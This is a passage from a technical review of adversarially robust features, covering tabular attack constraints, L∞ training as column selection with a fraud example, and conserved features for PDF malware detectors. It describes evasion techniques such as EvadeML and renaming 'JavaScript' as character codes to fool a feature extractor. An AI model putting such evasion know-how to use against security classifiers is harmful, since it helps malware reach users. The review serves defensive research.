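Features can also resist attack because they ignore an irrelevant difference. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that separates general signs of AI authorship from the style of a particular language model. Three word- and character-level attacks succeeded much less often against it than against BERT, a standard text model, even on text from a model family absent from the training data. Plots show that the general features no longer group texts by the model that wrote them, but don't show what these features respond to instead.

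*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) describes a classifier trained with random letter changes and one-step attacks on embeddings. Three explanation methods identify the words that influence a prediction, and a small language model turns them into a plain-language warning. One-step training failed badly in Elimadi's early attempt, so this classifier needs testing with a multi-step attack before anyone treats these words as robust evidence.

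Explanations can also be made stable without adversarial training. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) compares explanations from six language models after the input text is changed by word swaps, deletions, shuffling, or translation into another language and back. Explanations from the larger, text-generating models flipped 73% less often on average than those from BERT and a similar model, and stability improved by 44% from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. A study of robust training should therefore include a larger standard model for comparison.

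Robust text features are not necessarily easier for people to understand. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues that robust features match human perception in images but not in some other kinds of data, where adversarial training can make explanations less faithful to the model.

### Which changes to a table are possible

A realistic perturbation set for a table starts with limits for each column, because an attack that ignores them can produce invalid values. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack on network traffic records put values as high as 247,739 in a column of category codes. A version restricted to valid values avoided this and took little extra time.

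Some values cannot change at all. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) gives age and blood type as examples. Columns also depend on one another, so a customer can't have more late payments than total payments. Researchers enforce this kind of constraint least often, and only 13 of the reviewed studies combined it with fixed columns and valid ranges.

Constraints make attacks harder, and researchers who saw constrained attacks fail sometimes concluded that the constraints protect the model. *CaFA* (2025) presents an attack that respects the rules of a database and keeps the adversary's effort low. It succeeds more often than leading attacks, with less effort, so some of the apparent protection was probably due to weak attacks.

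### How an L∞ adversary selects columns

For a linear model, we can work out exactly the worst change to a row when an adversary may change every column by up to ε. The model computes a score w·x, the sum of each column's value times its weight, and predicts the label y (+1 or −1) from the score's sign. The margin y·(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right.

1. Changing column i by δᵢ changes the margin by y·wᵢ·δᵢ.
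2. The lowest value this can take is −ε·|wᵢ|. The adversary reaches it by moving the column by ε in the direction that hurts, δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ).
3. The adversary does this in every column at once.

The worst-case margin is therefore

y·(w·x) − ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

Let aᵢ = E[y·xᵢ] be the strength of column i, after shifting the column so that its two class means are equally far from zero. A unit of weight with the right sign raises the average margin by |aᵢ|, but it now also lowers the worst case by ε, whichever column it is on. The weight therefore helps only if |aᵢ| is greater than ε.

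Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, proved how this affects training. For a column that is independent of the others within each class, one training step changes the size of a non-zero weight by an average of at most

s·(|aᵢ| − ε),

if the weight has the right sign. Here s is the average slope of the loss, which is never negative and is larger when the model makes more errors. A column weaker than ε thus loses weight on average. If the weight is exactly zero, the next step moves it by s·aᵢ, so ordinary gradient steps leave weak columns hovering around zero, although the best value is exactly zero.

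The same thing happens in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) shows that an L∞ adversary with radius δ turns each squared error into (|y − x·β| + δ·‖β‖₁)², where β is the list of weights and ‖β‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that the solutions resemble those of the lasso, ordinary regression with a penalty on ‖β‖₁. An L2 adversary acts more like a penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights but rarely to zero, so L∞ is the better choice for selecting columns.

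### An example with three columns

Suppose an online shop wants to detect fraudulent orders (y = +1) from three columns: the value of the order, the time of day, and how new the customer's account is. The columns are independent within each class and scaled so that higher values suggest fraud. Order value has a mean of 1.0y and a standard deviation of 1. The other two columns each have a mean of 0.2y and a standard deviation of 0.2. A fraudster can change the order value and time of day by up to 0.3 but cannot make an account older.

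The best standard classifier weights each column by its mean divided by the noise variance, so the weights are 1, 5 and 5. A fraudulent order with values 1.2, 0.1 and 0.3 then scores 1.2 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.2. An L∞ adversary that could change all three columns would lower the score by 0.3 × 11 = 3.3, to −0.1, and the order would pass as honest. The real fraudster can lower it by only 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, to 1.4, so the classifier still catches the order.

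To get the best robust weights, we use the soft-thresholding rule from earlier, with a separate radius for each column. If all three radii are 0.3, the second and third columns are both too weak and drop out. If the radius for account age is zero, that column keeps its full weight:

| Classifier | Weights | Unaltered | First two columns attacked | All three attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 5, 5 | 95.8% | 75.6% | 43.1% |
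| Trained against changes to all columns | 0.7, 0, 0 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Trained against possible changes only | 0.7, 0, 5 | 91.8% | 88.9% | 49.7% |

The classifier in the second row is hardly better than the standard one against the real fraudster, even though its ordinary accuracy is almost 12 points lower. Time of day and account newness have identical statistics here, so no method based only on the data could determine which one to keep.

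Which columns are removed also depends on their units. If the shop first standardised the columns, each would have a mean of about 0.71, and a single radius of 0.3 would remove none of them. Each column's radius should therefore be based on how much an adversary can change that column, in its own units.

An adversary may also face a price for each change instead of a fixed limit. Suppose lowering the order value by one unit costs the fraudster $20, shifting the time by one unit costs $5, and the budget is $3. Against the standard classifier, a dollar spent on the order value lowers the score by 1/20 = 0.05, and a dollar spent on the time lowers it by 5/5 = 1. The fraudster therefore spends the whole budget on the time and lowers the score by 3. In general, the score falls by the budget times the largest ratio of weight to price, so training against this adversary penalises only the column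 with the largest ratio. A weak column can keep its weight as long as another column has a higher ratio, which makes such training less suitable for selecting columns.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) extends the idea to adversaries who weigh the cost of an attack against its gain. On three realistic datasets, training against such adversaries also protected models from adversaries with a fixed budget. The defender must estimate the costs, the budget and the value of a successful attack, and a wrong estimate could be as harmful as the wrong radii in the example.

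### Shorter explanations

Chalasani and colleagues tested whether column selection also makes predictions easier to explain. They used integrated gradients, a method that takes the difference between the model's outputs for an input and a reference input and divides it among the columns. For a linear model, each column's share is proportional to its weight times the difference in its value between the two inputs, so a column with zero weight gets no share.

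They measured how concentrated the shares are with the Gini index, which is 0 if all columns contribute equally and close to 1 if only one contributes. They then compared L∞ adversarial training with standard training plus an L1 penalty on the weights. The two tables were Mushroom, which has 22 categorical columns for telling edible mushrooms from inedible ones, and Spambase, which has 57 numerical columns describing emails. Both used logistic regression, and the image datasets used deep networks:

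| Dataset | Rise in Gini index, adversarial | Rise in Gini index, L1 penalty | Accuracy lost, adversarial | Accuracy lost, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% | 1.51% |

For the tables, the L1 penalty did about as well as adversarial training, as the derivation would suggest. Someone who wants only a short list of columns from a linear model can use the penalty instead. Adversarial training has a clear advantage for deep networks, where sparse weights don't guarantee that few inputs affect the output.

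The Mushroom adversary is also unrealistic. The model receives each category as a column of 0s and 1s, and the adversary changes these values by 0.1. Changing "brown cap" from 1 to 0.9 doesn't correspond to any change in a real mushroom. Training against this adversary simplifies the model, but it doesn't show that the remaining columns withstand real changes.

Chalasani and colleagues also proved that, for linear models with common losses, L∞ adversarial training is the same as standard training with a penalty on unstable explanations. The shares add up to the change in the loss, and under the worst perturbation they all have the same sign, so the sum of their absolute values is the rise in loss that the adversary causes.

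A deep network has no single weight per column, but the gradient of its output plays a similar role for small changes to the input. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that L∞ adversarial training acts as a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and proves a theorem about the resulting sparsity for two-layer ReLU networks. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports a similar effect on student data, where adversarially trained networks relied on fewer features than standard ones and each feature's importance varied less across five random starts. With few training examples, though, the robust networks tended to overfit.

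### Features that malware cannot lose

The fraud example assumed that we know which column can't change. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, found such columns automatically for classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone stops the file from doing harm. One of their classifiers, SL2013, has 6,087 yes-or-no columns, each recording whether a file contains a certain structure, such as a script that runs when the file opens. The search works as follows:

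1. Delete one object from a malicious file and open the result in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the file does.
2. If the malicious behaviour stops, mark the corresponding feature as possibly conserved.
3. Replace the object with a harmless one from another file and test again. Keep the feature only if the malicious behaviour stops this time too.
4. Repeat for many malicious files and pool the results. Drop a feature, along with any that depend on it, if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was essential.

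This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for a related classifier called Hidost, and four for a binarized version of a third, PDFRate. When an L1 penalty was used to select eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved ones, and all eight conserved features were included only when the penalty was weak enough to select 510. Tong and colleagues explain that some of the best predictors, such as a missing author name, merely reflect an attacker's laziness and are easy for the attacker to correct.

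An adversary who can't change a feature can't lower its usefulness, so the feature's γ equals its ρ, though ρ may be small. For example, one of the eight conserved features records whether the file has a list of pages, which harmless files usually have too. A classifier that used only these eight features withstood every attack by EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a file and checks in the sandbox that it is still malicious. On ordinary files, however, the classifier missed 11% of malicious ones at a setting that flagged 4% of harmless ones.

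It worked better to keep all the features and tell the training adversary that it could not change the conserved ones. The table shows the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to fool the classifier:

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | 2% |
| Adversarial, any feature can change | 62% | 70% |
| Adversarial, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Retrained on files made by EvadeML | 96% | 98% |

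Retraining on EvadeML's files worked well here but mostly failed against other attacks. Against MalGAN, which adds features of harmless files to malicious ones, the retrained classifiers' robustness fell to 0% in most cases. The classifiers whose conserved features were held fixed during training stopped MalGAN every time.

A feature can be essential to the program and still be easy to hide from the classifier. Tong and colleagues rewrote names such as "JavaScript" as numerical character codes, which PDF readers decode but PDFRate's feature extractor did not. This changed the conserved columns, but the malware still worked. Robustness fell to 0% for the classifier that used only conserved features, but was 98% for the one that used all features and had trained with the conserved ones fixed. Tests on real files are therefore necessary even when a column seems impossible to change, because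 the classifier receives only what the extractor records.

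## How well robust features predict on new tasks and under changed conditions

Calling robust features "better" may mean that they predict labels on the original task, that they predict labels on a new task, or that a predictor built on them keeps working when the data come from a different source. The evidence differs for each claim.

For ordinary photographs, the claim about the original task is usually false. Adversarial training at an L2 radius of 3 lowers an ImageNet ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy by about 13 points. The other two claims, about new tasks and changed data sources, require different things of a feature. On a new task, someone fits a new predictor to new labels, and it doesn't have to use features that don't help. When only the data source changes, the old predictor stays in use, and it fails if the features it relies on no longer match the labels.

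### Frozen features and full retraining

Researchers test features on a new task in two ways. They can freeze the network and train a new linear layer on the activations of its penultimate layer, which tests the features themselves. They can also retrain the whole network from its existing weights, which changes the features.

Salman and colleagues compared robust and standard networks on twelve image datasets, using both frozen features and full retraining, and chose the best architecture and radius for each. With frozen features, the best robust network beat the best standard one on all twelve. The gain was 21 points on CIFAR-100, but at most 0.22 points on textures, flowers and pets. With full retraining, the largest gain was 3 points, and the standard networks were slightly ahead on flowers and pets.

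The best radius depends heavily on the task. These are the accuracies of a linear layer on a frozen ResNet-50:

| New task | Radius 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 85.35% | 92.86% | 94.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 65.61% | 77.14% | 79.43% |
| Aircraft models | 37.27% | 38.79% | 41.83% | 39.32% |
| Bird species | 48.35% | 49.19% | 45.38% | 37.10% |
| Pet breeds | 90.92% | 91.05% | 87.84% | 82.54% |
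| Textures | 68.14% | 68.21% | 63.97% | 59.59% |

At radius 3, a common choice for visualising features, the robust ResNet-50 beats the standard one on only three of the twelve tasks, the first three in the table.

Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution explains much of this pattern. CIFAR images are tiny, so they lack fine detail even when enlarged to ImageNet size. To test this explanation, they shrank the images in all the datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The best radius for the ResNet-50 was then between 1 and 5 on every task. On pet breeds, the standard network's accuracy fell to 53.98%, while that of the network trained at radius 1 fell only to 70.16%. Robust features thus seem most useful when the images lack fine detail.

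Some of the gains may have little to do with robustness. For bird species, food and scenes, the best robust result comes from the widest network at a radius of 0.01, which allows an average change of less than a hundredth of a brightness step per value. On CIFAR-10, this network scored 89.90% and the standard network of the same width scored 79.81%. At half the width, the same radius made almost no difference (80.98% and 81.31%). Salman and colleagues repeated the fitting ten times but apparently trained each ImageNet network only once, so the widest standard network may have performed poorly by chance.

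The standard baseline also varies a lot between studies. With a standard ResNet-50 from ImageNet and a new layer for CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues got 79.61%. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, got 84.72%, and Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, got 90.49%. Shafahi and colleagues' robust network did worse than their standard one, at 88.33%. Their use of L∞ perturbations can't fully explain this, because a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained at an L∞ radius of 4/255 reached 93.35%. Fitting details, such as how the pictures are cropped and which normalisation values stay fixed, probably account for part of the difference. A large gain over a weakly fitted baseline is therefore poor evidence that robust features are better.

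### Few labelled examples

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, varied the number of labelled pictures. They took a standard ResNet-50 and one trained at an L2 radius of 3, froze the early layers and retrained the last nine convolutional layers along with a new output layer. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers:

| Training pictures | SVHN, standard | SVHN, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust |
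|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.50% | 37.90% | 48.49% | 51.89% |
| 400 | 37.30% | 61.97% | 66.84% | 71.65% |
| 1,600 | 62.14% | 77.84% | 79.74% | 83.76% |
| 6,400 | 82.63% | 90.46% | 87.28% | 90.91% |
| 25,600 | 92.24% | 94.36% | 93.93% | 94.92% |
| All | 95.33% | 96.02% | 95.36% | 95.86% |

The robust network's lead is largest when labels are scarce and almost disappears when they are plentiful. On the full SVHN set, a network trained from random weights reached 96.53% accuracy, higher than both pretrained networks. All six of Utrera and colleagues' target datasets contain small images, so their results don't show whether robust features also help with detailed photographs when labels are scarce.

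Training methods that need less compute also helped on ImageNet. Training with a one-step attack gave almost as much benefit as training with a twenty-step attack. Training with random noise helped too, but clearly less.

### Why discarding information can help

Terzi and colleagues offer an explanation based on Fisher information, which here measures how sensitive the activations are to small changes in the input. A perturbation of length ε changes the activations' distribution by at most about ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue of a sensitivity matrix, while random noise of the same length changes it by ½ε² times the average eigenvalue. If there are 100 directions, one with an eigenvalue of 50 and the rest with 0.5, the average is about 1, so adversarial training penalises the most sensitive direction about fifty times as heavily as noise does.

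A standard network can rely on any delicate detail that separates its own classes, even one that is useless for other tasks, whereas a robust network has to rely on coarser content, such as shape, which is more likely to matter elsewhere. Terzi and colleagues argue that a robust network's weights also contain less information about its training set. Their derivation uses several approximations and doesn't prove that accuracy on a new task will rise.

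Robust features were predicted to help most on tasks unlike the original one. After training on ImageNet, the robust network scored 76.90% on SVHN and the standard one 50.46%. On dog breeds, whose pictures come from ImageNet itself, the standard network scored 88.39% and the robust one 66.25%. The standard network also scored higher on birds, cars, flowers and indoor scenes.

This comparison can't separate the effect of distance from that of resolution, because the distant tasks all had small pictures and the similar ones had detailed photographs. Terzi and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-100 as the source mostly avoid this problem because all the pictures are small. The standard network scored higher on the similar CIFAR-10 (80.18% against 74.47%), while the robust one scored higher on the more distant SVHN (70.61% against 55.60%), so distance seems to matter by itself. When they retrained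 the whole network, the two scored within one percentage point of each other on every task.

### Carrying robustness over

Shafahi and colleagues also measured how much robustness a network keeps when a new layer is fitted on top of it for another task. They started with a robust ImageNet network that was about 27% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack with an L∞ radius of 5/255. After they fitted a new layer to unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the network classified 22.66% of images correctly under the same attack, compared with 0.01% for the standard network. Adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10 gave 53.11%, more than twice as much.

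A network loses this inherited robustness when too many of its layers are retrained on unaltered pictures. In another experiment, Shafahi and colleagues started with robust CIFAR networks and retrained progressively more layers, starting from the end. Robustness stayed the same or rose slightly when they retrained only the last layers, then dropped suddenly when they included earlier ones. Full retraining gives the best ordinary accuracy, but it is the wrong choice for someone who needs robust features afterwards.

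With few images per class, freezing the robust network gave the best average accuracy across unaltered and attacked images. With more images per class, adversarial retraining on the new task was more robust but less accurate on unaltered images, and it took about three times as much computation.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that networks that resisted attacks better on ImageNet mostly kept their lead after researchers fitted linear layers for new tasks, though their level of robustness carried over less reliably than their ranking. This suggests that researchers could use ImageNet robustness to screen networks before adapting them.

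### Large pretrained encoders

The experiments from 2019 and 2020 used ResNets trained on labelled photographs. Today's usual baseline is a much larger encoder (a network that turns a picture into a list of features) trained on far more data. *DINOv3* (2025) describes one trained without labels or adversarial training. Its developers froze the encoder, fitted a linear layer to ImageNet, and tested it on images from other sources. DINOv3 beat its predecessor, DINOv2, by 10 points on artistic renditions of objects, 6 on sketches and 13 on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual positions. DINOv2 had already reached 87.3% on ImageNet, compared with 62.83% for the ResNet-50 trained at radius 3. The encoders differ in size and data as well as training method, so this comparison is weak evidence about adversarial training itself. But beating a standard ResNet-50 is no longer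 a good enough reason to use robust features.

CLIP allows a closer comparison, because researchers can start with the standard encoder and continue its training on attacked pictures. They usually test zero-shot accuracy, without any training on the new task. CLIP picks the class name whose text vector best matches the picture's vector. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that robust CLIP models did much better under attack on 13 datasets but lost some ordinary accuracy. The same trade-off appears on the original task, whereas Salman and colleagues found a gain on new tasks. A linear layer fitted to robust CLIP features might still do better than one fitted to standard CLIP features, but zero-shot tests don't measure this.

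How well robust features predict on new tasks also depends on the training method. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that TeCoA, which trains on attacked pictures with class labels, tends to overfit to those classes, and that FARE reduces this problem by leaving out the labels and the text encoder. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) instead uses attacked web pictures with their original captions. A medium-sized CLIP model trained on 100,000 such pairs averaged 56.07% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 33.62% under AutoAttack across 14 datasets. The attack radius was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius for CIFAR-10, so robust features from CLIP are still fragile by that standard. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) finds that larger encoders are more accurate on both unaltered and attacked pictures.

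Adversarial training on the new task can also work poorly when it starts from a standard encoder. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) tested two such encoders on five datasets at perturbation radii from 1/255 to 9/255. Ordinary accuracy was often far below that of standard retraining, and training sometimes failed altogether. The proposed remedy is to vary the radius on a schedule during training.

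Robust CLIP encoders match human judgements of similarity better, so they may be the better choice for searching or grouping pictures by appearance, even if they are worse at naming objects.

### A cue that passes every robustness test

Suppose we want to tell waterbirds (y = +1) from landbirds (y = −1) using two numbers. Bird shape has mean y and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Background is +2 for water and −2 for land, and matches the label in 95% of pictures. The adversary can change either number by up to 0.5. We then collect new pictures in which the background matches the label only half the time, and keep the old scaling:

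| | Bird shape | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original source: ρ | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Original source: γ | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Original source: accuracy alone, attacked | 69% | 95% |
| New source: ρ | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| New source: accuracy alone, unaltered | 84% | 50% |

On the original source, the background is a better predictor than bird shape by every measure. A stronger attack wouldn't help, because the adversary in the example already makes the worst change allowed. Turning water into land changes the background by 4, which is eight times the radius and therefore outside the perturbation set, but an ordinary photo of a duck on a lawn includes that change.

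Real networks show the same weakness. Moayeri and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which 95% of the training pictures show the bird on its usual background. They fitted linear layers to frozen ImageNet networks and compared accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds. All ten networks trained against L2 perturbations had a larger accuracy gap than the matching standard network, as did six of the ten trained against L∞ perturbations. Fitting a new layer didn't solve the problem here because the new training pictures contained the same accidental cue.

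Moayeri and colleagues also compared each network's accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on corrupted images and on ObjectNet. Corruptions such as blur and noise lowered accuracy by roughly the same proportion in standard and robust networks, but robust networks lost a larger proportion on ObjectNet. Corruptions affect both the object and the background, whereas ObjectNet shows objects against unusual backgrounds. ObjectNet also varies the viewpoint and the object's rotation, so the Waterbirds result is better evidence about backgrounds specifically.

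*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites two studies from 2020 as evidence that adversarial robustness does not carry over to changes in the data source. Anyone who expects such changes therefore has to test how a model performs under them.

### Predicting neural responses

Neuroscientists use network features to predict how brain cells respond to pictures or sounds. They usually fit a regression from a layer's activations to each cell's recorded responses, then test it on new stimuli. Robust features often do well in this test. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that robust networks predicted responses in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than standard networks did, for both architectures tested. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* finds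 that robust networks and networks trained on more data predicted responses better in both V1 and the later area V4. Its robust ResNet-50 was adversarially trained with an L2 radius of only 0.1.

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* used a large set of networks to compare several measures of how well a network recognises objects under changed conditions. Of these measures, only robustness to attacks predicted how well the network's features matched neural responses to naturalistic pictures.

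But natural stimuli can hide differences between models. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that various standard networks predicted neural responses about equally well, but that imperceptible perturbations could easily change their predictions. Robust networks' predictions were much more stable. In *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) synthesised sounds for which a standard and a robust network made different predictions, then played them to people in an fMRI scanner. The robust network predicted the responses substantially better in every auditory region tested, although there was no visible difference between the networks with natural sounds. This is the strongest evidence here because the experiment used stimuli on which the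 two networks' predictions differed.

Another measure gives the opposite result. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measures whether two systems lean towards the same class on the same pictures, which a good regression fit doesn't guarantee. The study used 3,200 pictures and recordings from two macaques, taken in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area. Nine robust networks from RobustBench agreed closely with one another but poorly with the monkeys. Robust features can therefore contain the information needed to predict individual cells and still organise objects differently from the brain. These studies differ in their measures, brain areas and radii, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

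### Helping people to learn

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, used robust networks to teach people to classify images. They measured how easy an image is to classify by a robust ResNet-50's logit for the correct class. They also altered images with gradient steps that raise this logit, whereas an adversarial attack would lower it.

People saw pictures of 16 kinds of animals for 17 milliseconds each. They named 75% of the original pictures correctly, and up to 84% of the enhanced ones. Three conventional ways to improve contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more than the enhancement did. Reznik and colleagues found that people and robust models disagreed on pictures built to expose disagreement, but Talbot and colleagues started with real photographs and strengthened the correct class.

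Beginners in the learning experiments trained on 128 pictures with feedback. The pictures were easy and strongly enhanced at first, then gradually became harder and less enhanced. The final test used new, unaltered pictures. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 60% for four species of moth, and from 38% to 47% for four kinds of skin lesion, where guessing would give 25%. Training also took 20% to 23% less time. The reported gains of 33% to 72% are increases in the margin above guessing, and they include a third task with colon tissue.

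Enhancement alone raised accuracy to 58% for moths and 45% for skin lesions. Showing easier pictures in random order without enhancement worked equally well. The full method was not significantly more accurate than either. None of these groups learned from pictures that a standard network had chosen or enhanced, so the learning experiments don't measure how much robustness contributed.

The method can also mislead learners. Strong enhancement made benign moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how varied they are. The skin data came mostly from people with pale skin, so enhanced melanomas might teach learners to expect melanomas to look only as they do on pale skin. If a network relies on an accidental cue, people trained on its enhanced images could learn to rely on it too.

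### Choosing robust, standard or combined features

A reasonable procedure is:

1. Fit a linear layer to the strongest standard encoder that the available hardware can run. Tune it as carefully as any alternative, with the same picture sizes and cropping.
2. If only accuracy on a new task matters, try robust networks at radii of about 0.1, 1 and 3. They are most promising when labels are scarce, pictures lack detail or the task is far from the original one. Choose the radius on validation data, and include a standard and a noise-trained network of the same architecture. Keep the standard encoder unless a robust network beats it.
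3. If someone may attack the inputs, use frozen robust features, or retrain adversarially if there are enough labels. Run AutoAttack on the finished predictor, through to the pixels.
4. If standard and robust features make different mistakes, standardise both sets and fit one sparse layer to all of them. Compare the result with a layer fitted to two standard networks from different random starts, since extra features can help whether or not they are robust. If attacks matter, repeat step 3, because the adversary can now exploit the standard features.
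5. If the data source may change, hold out an entire source, such as one hospital or one camera. Measure each feature's ρ there, and look for features whose link to the label weakens or reverses. Where possible, also edit the suspected cue, for example by swapping backgrounds. Do this for standard features too.
6. If the aim is to predict neural responses or teach people, start with robust features, but put a standard network through the same procedure. For neural responses, include stimuli on which the two networks disagree. For teaching, test people on unaltered pictures from a source that the network has never seen.
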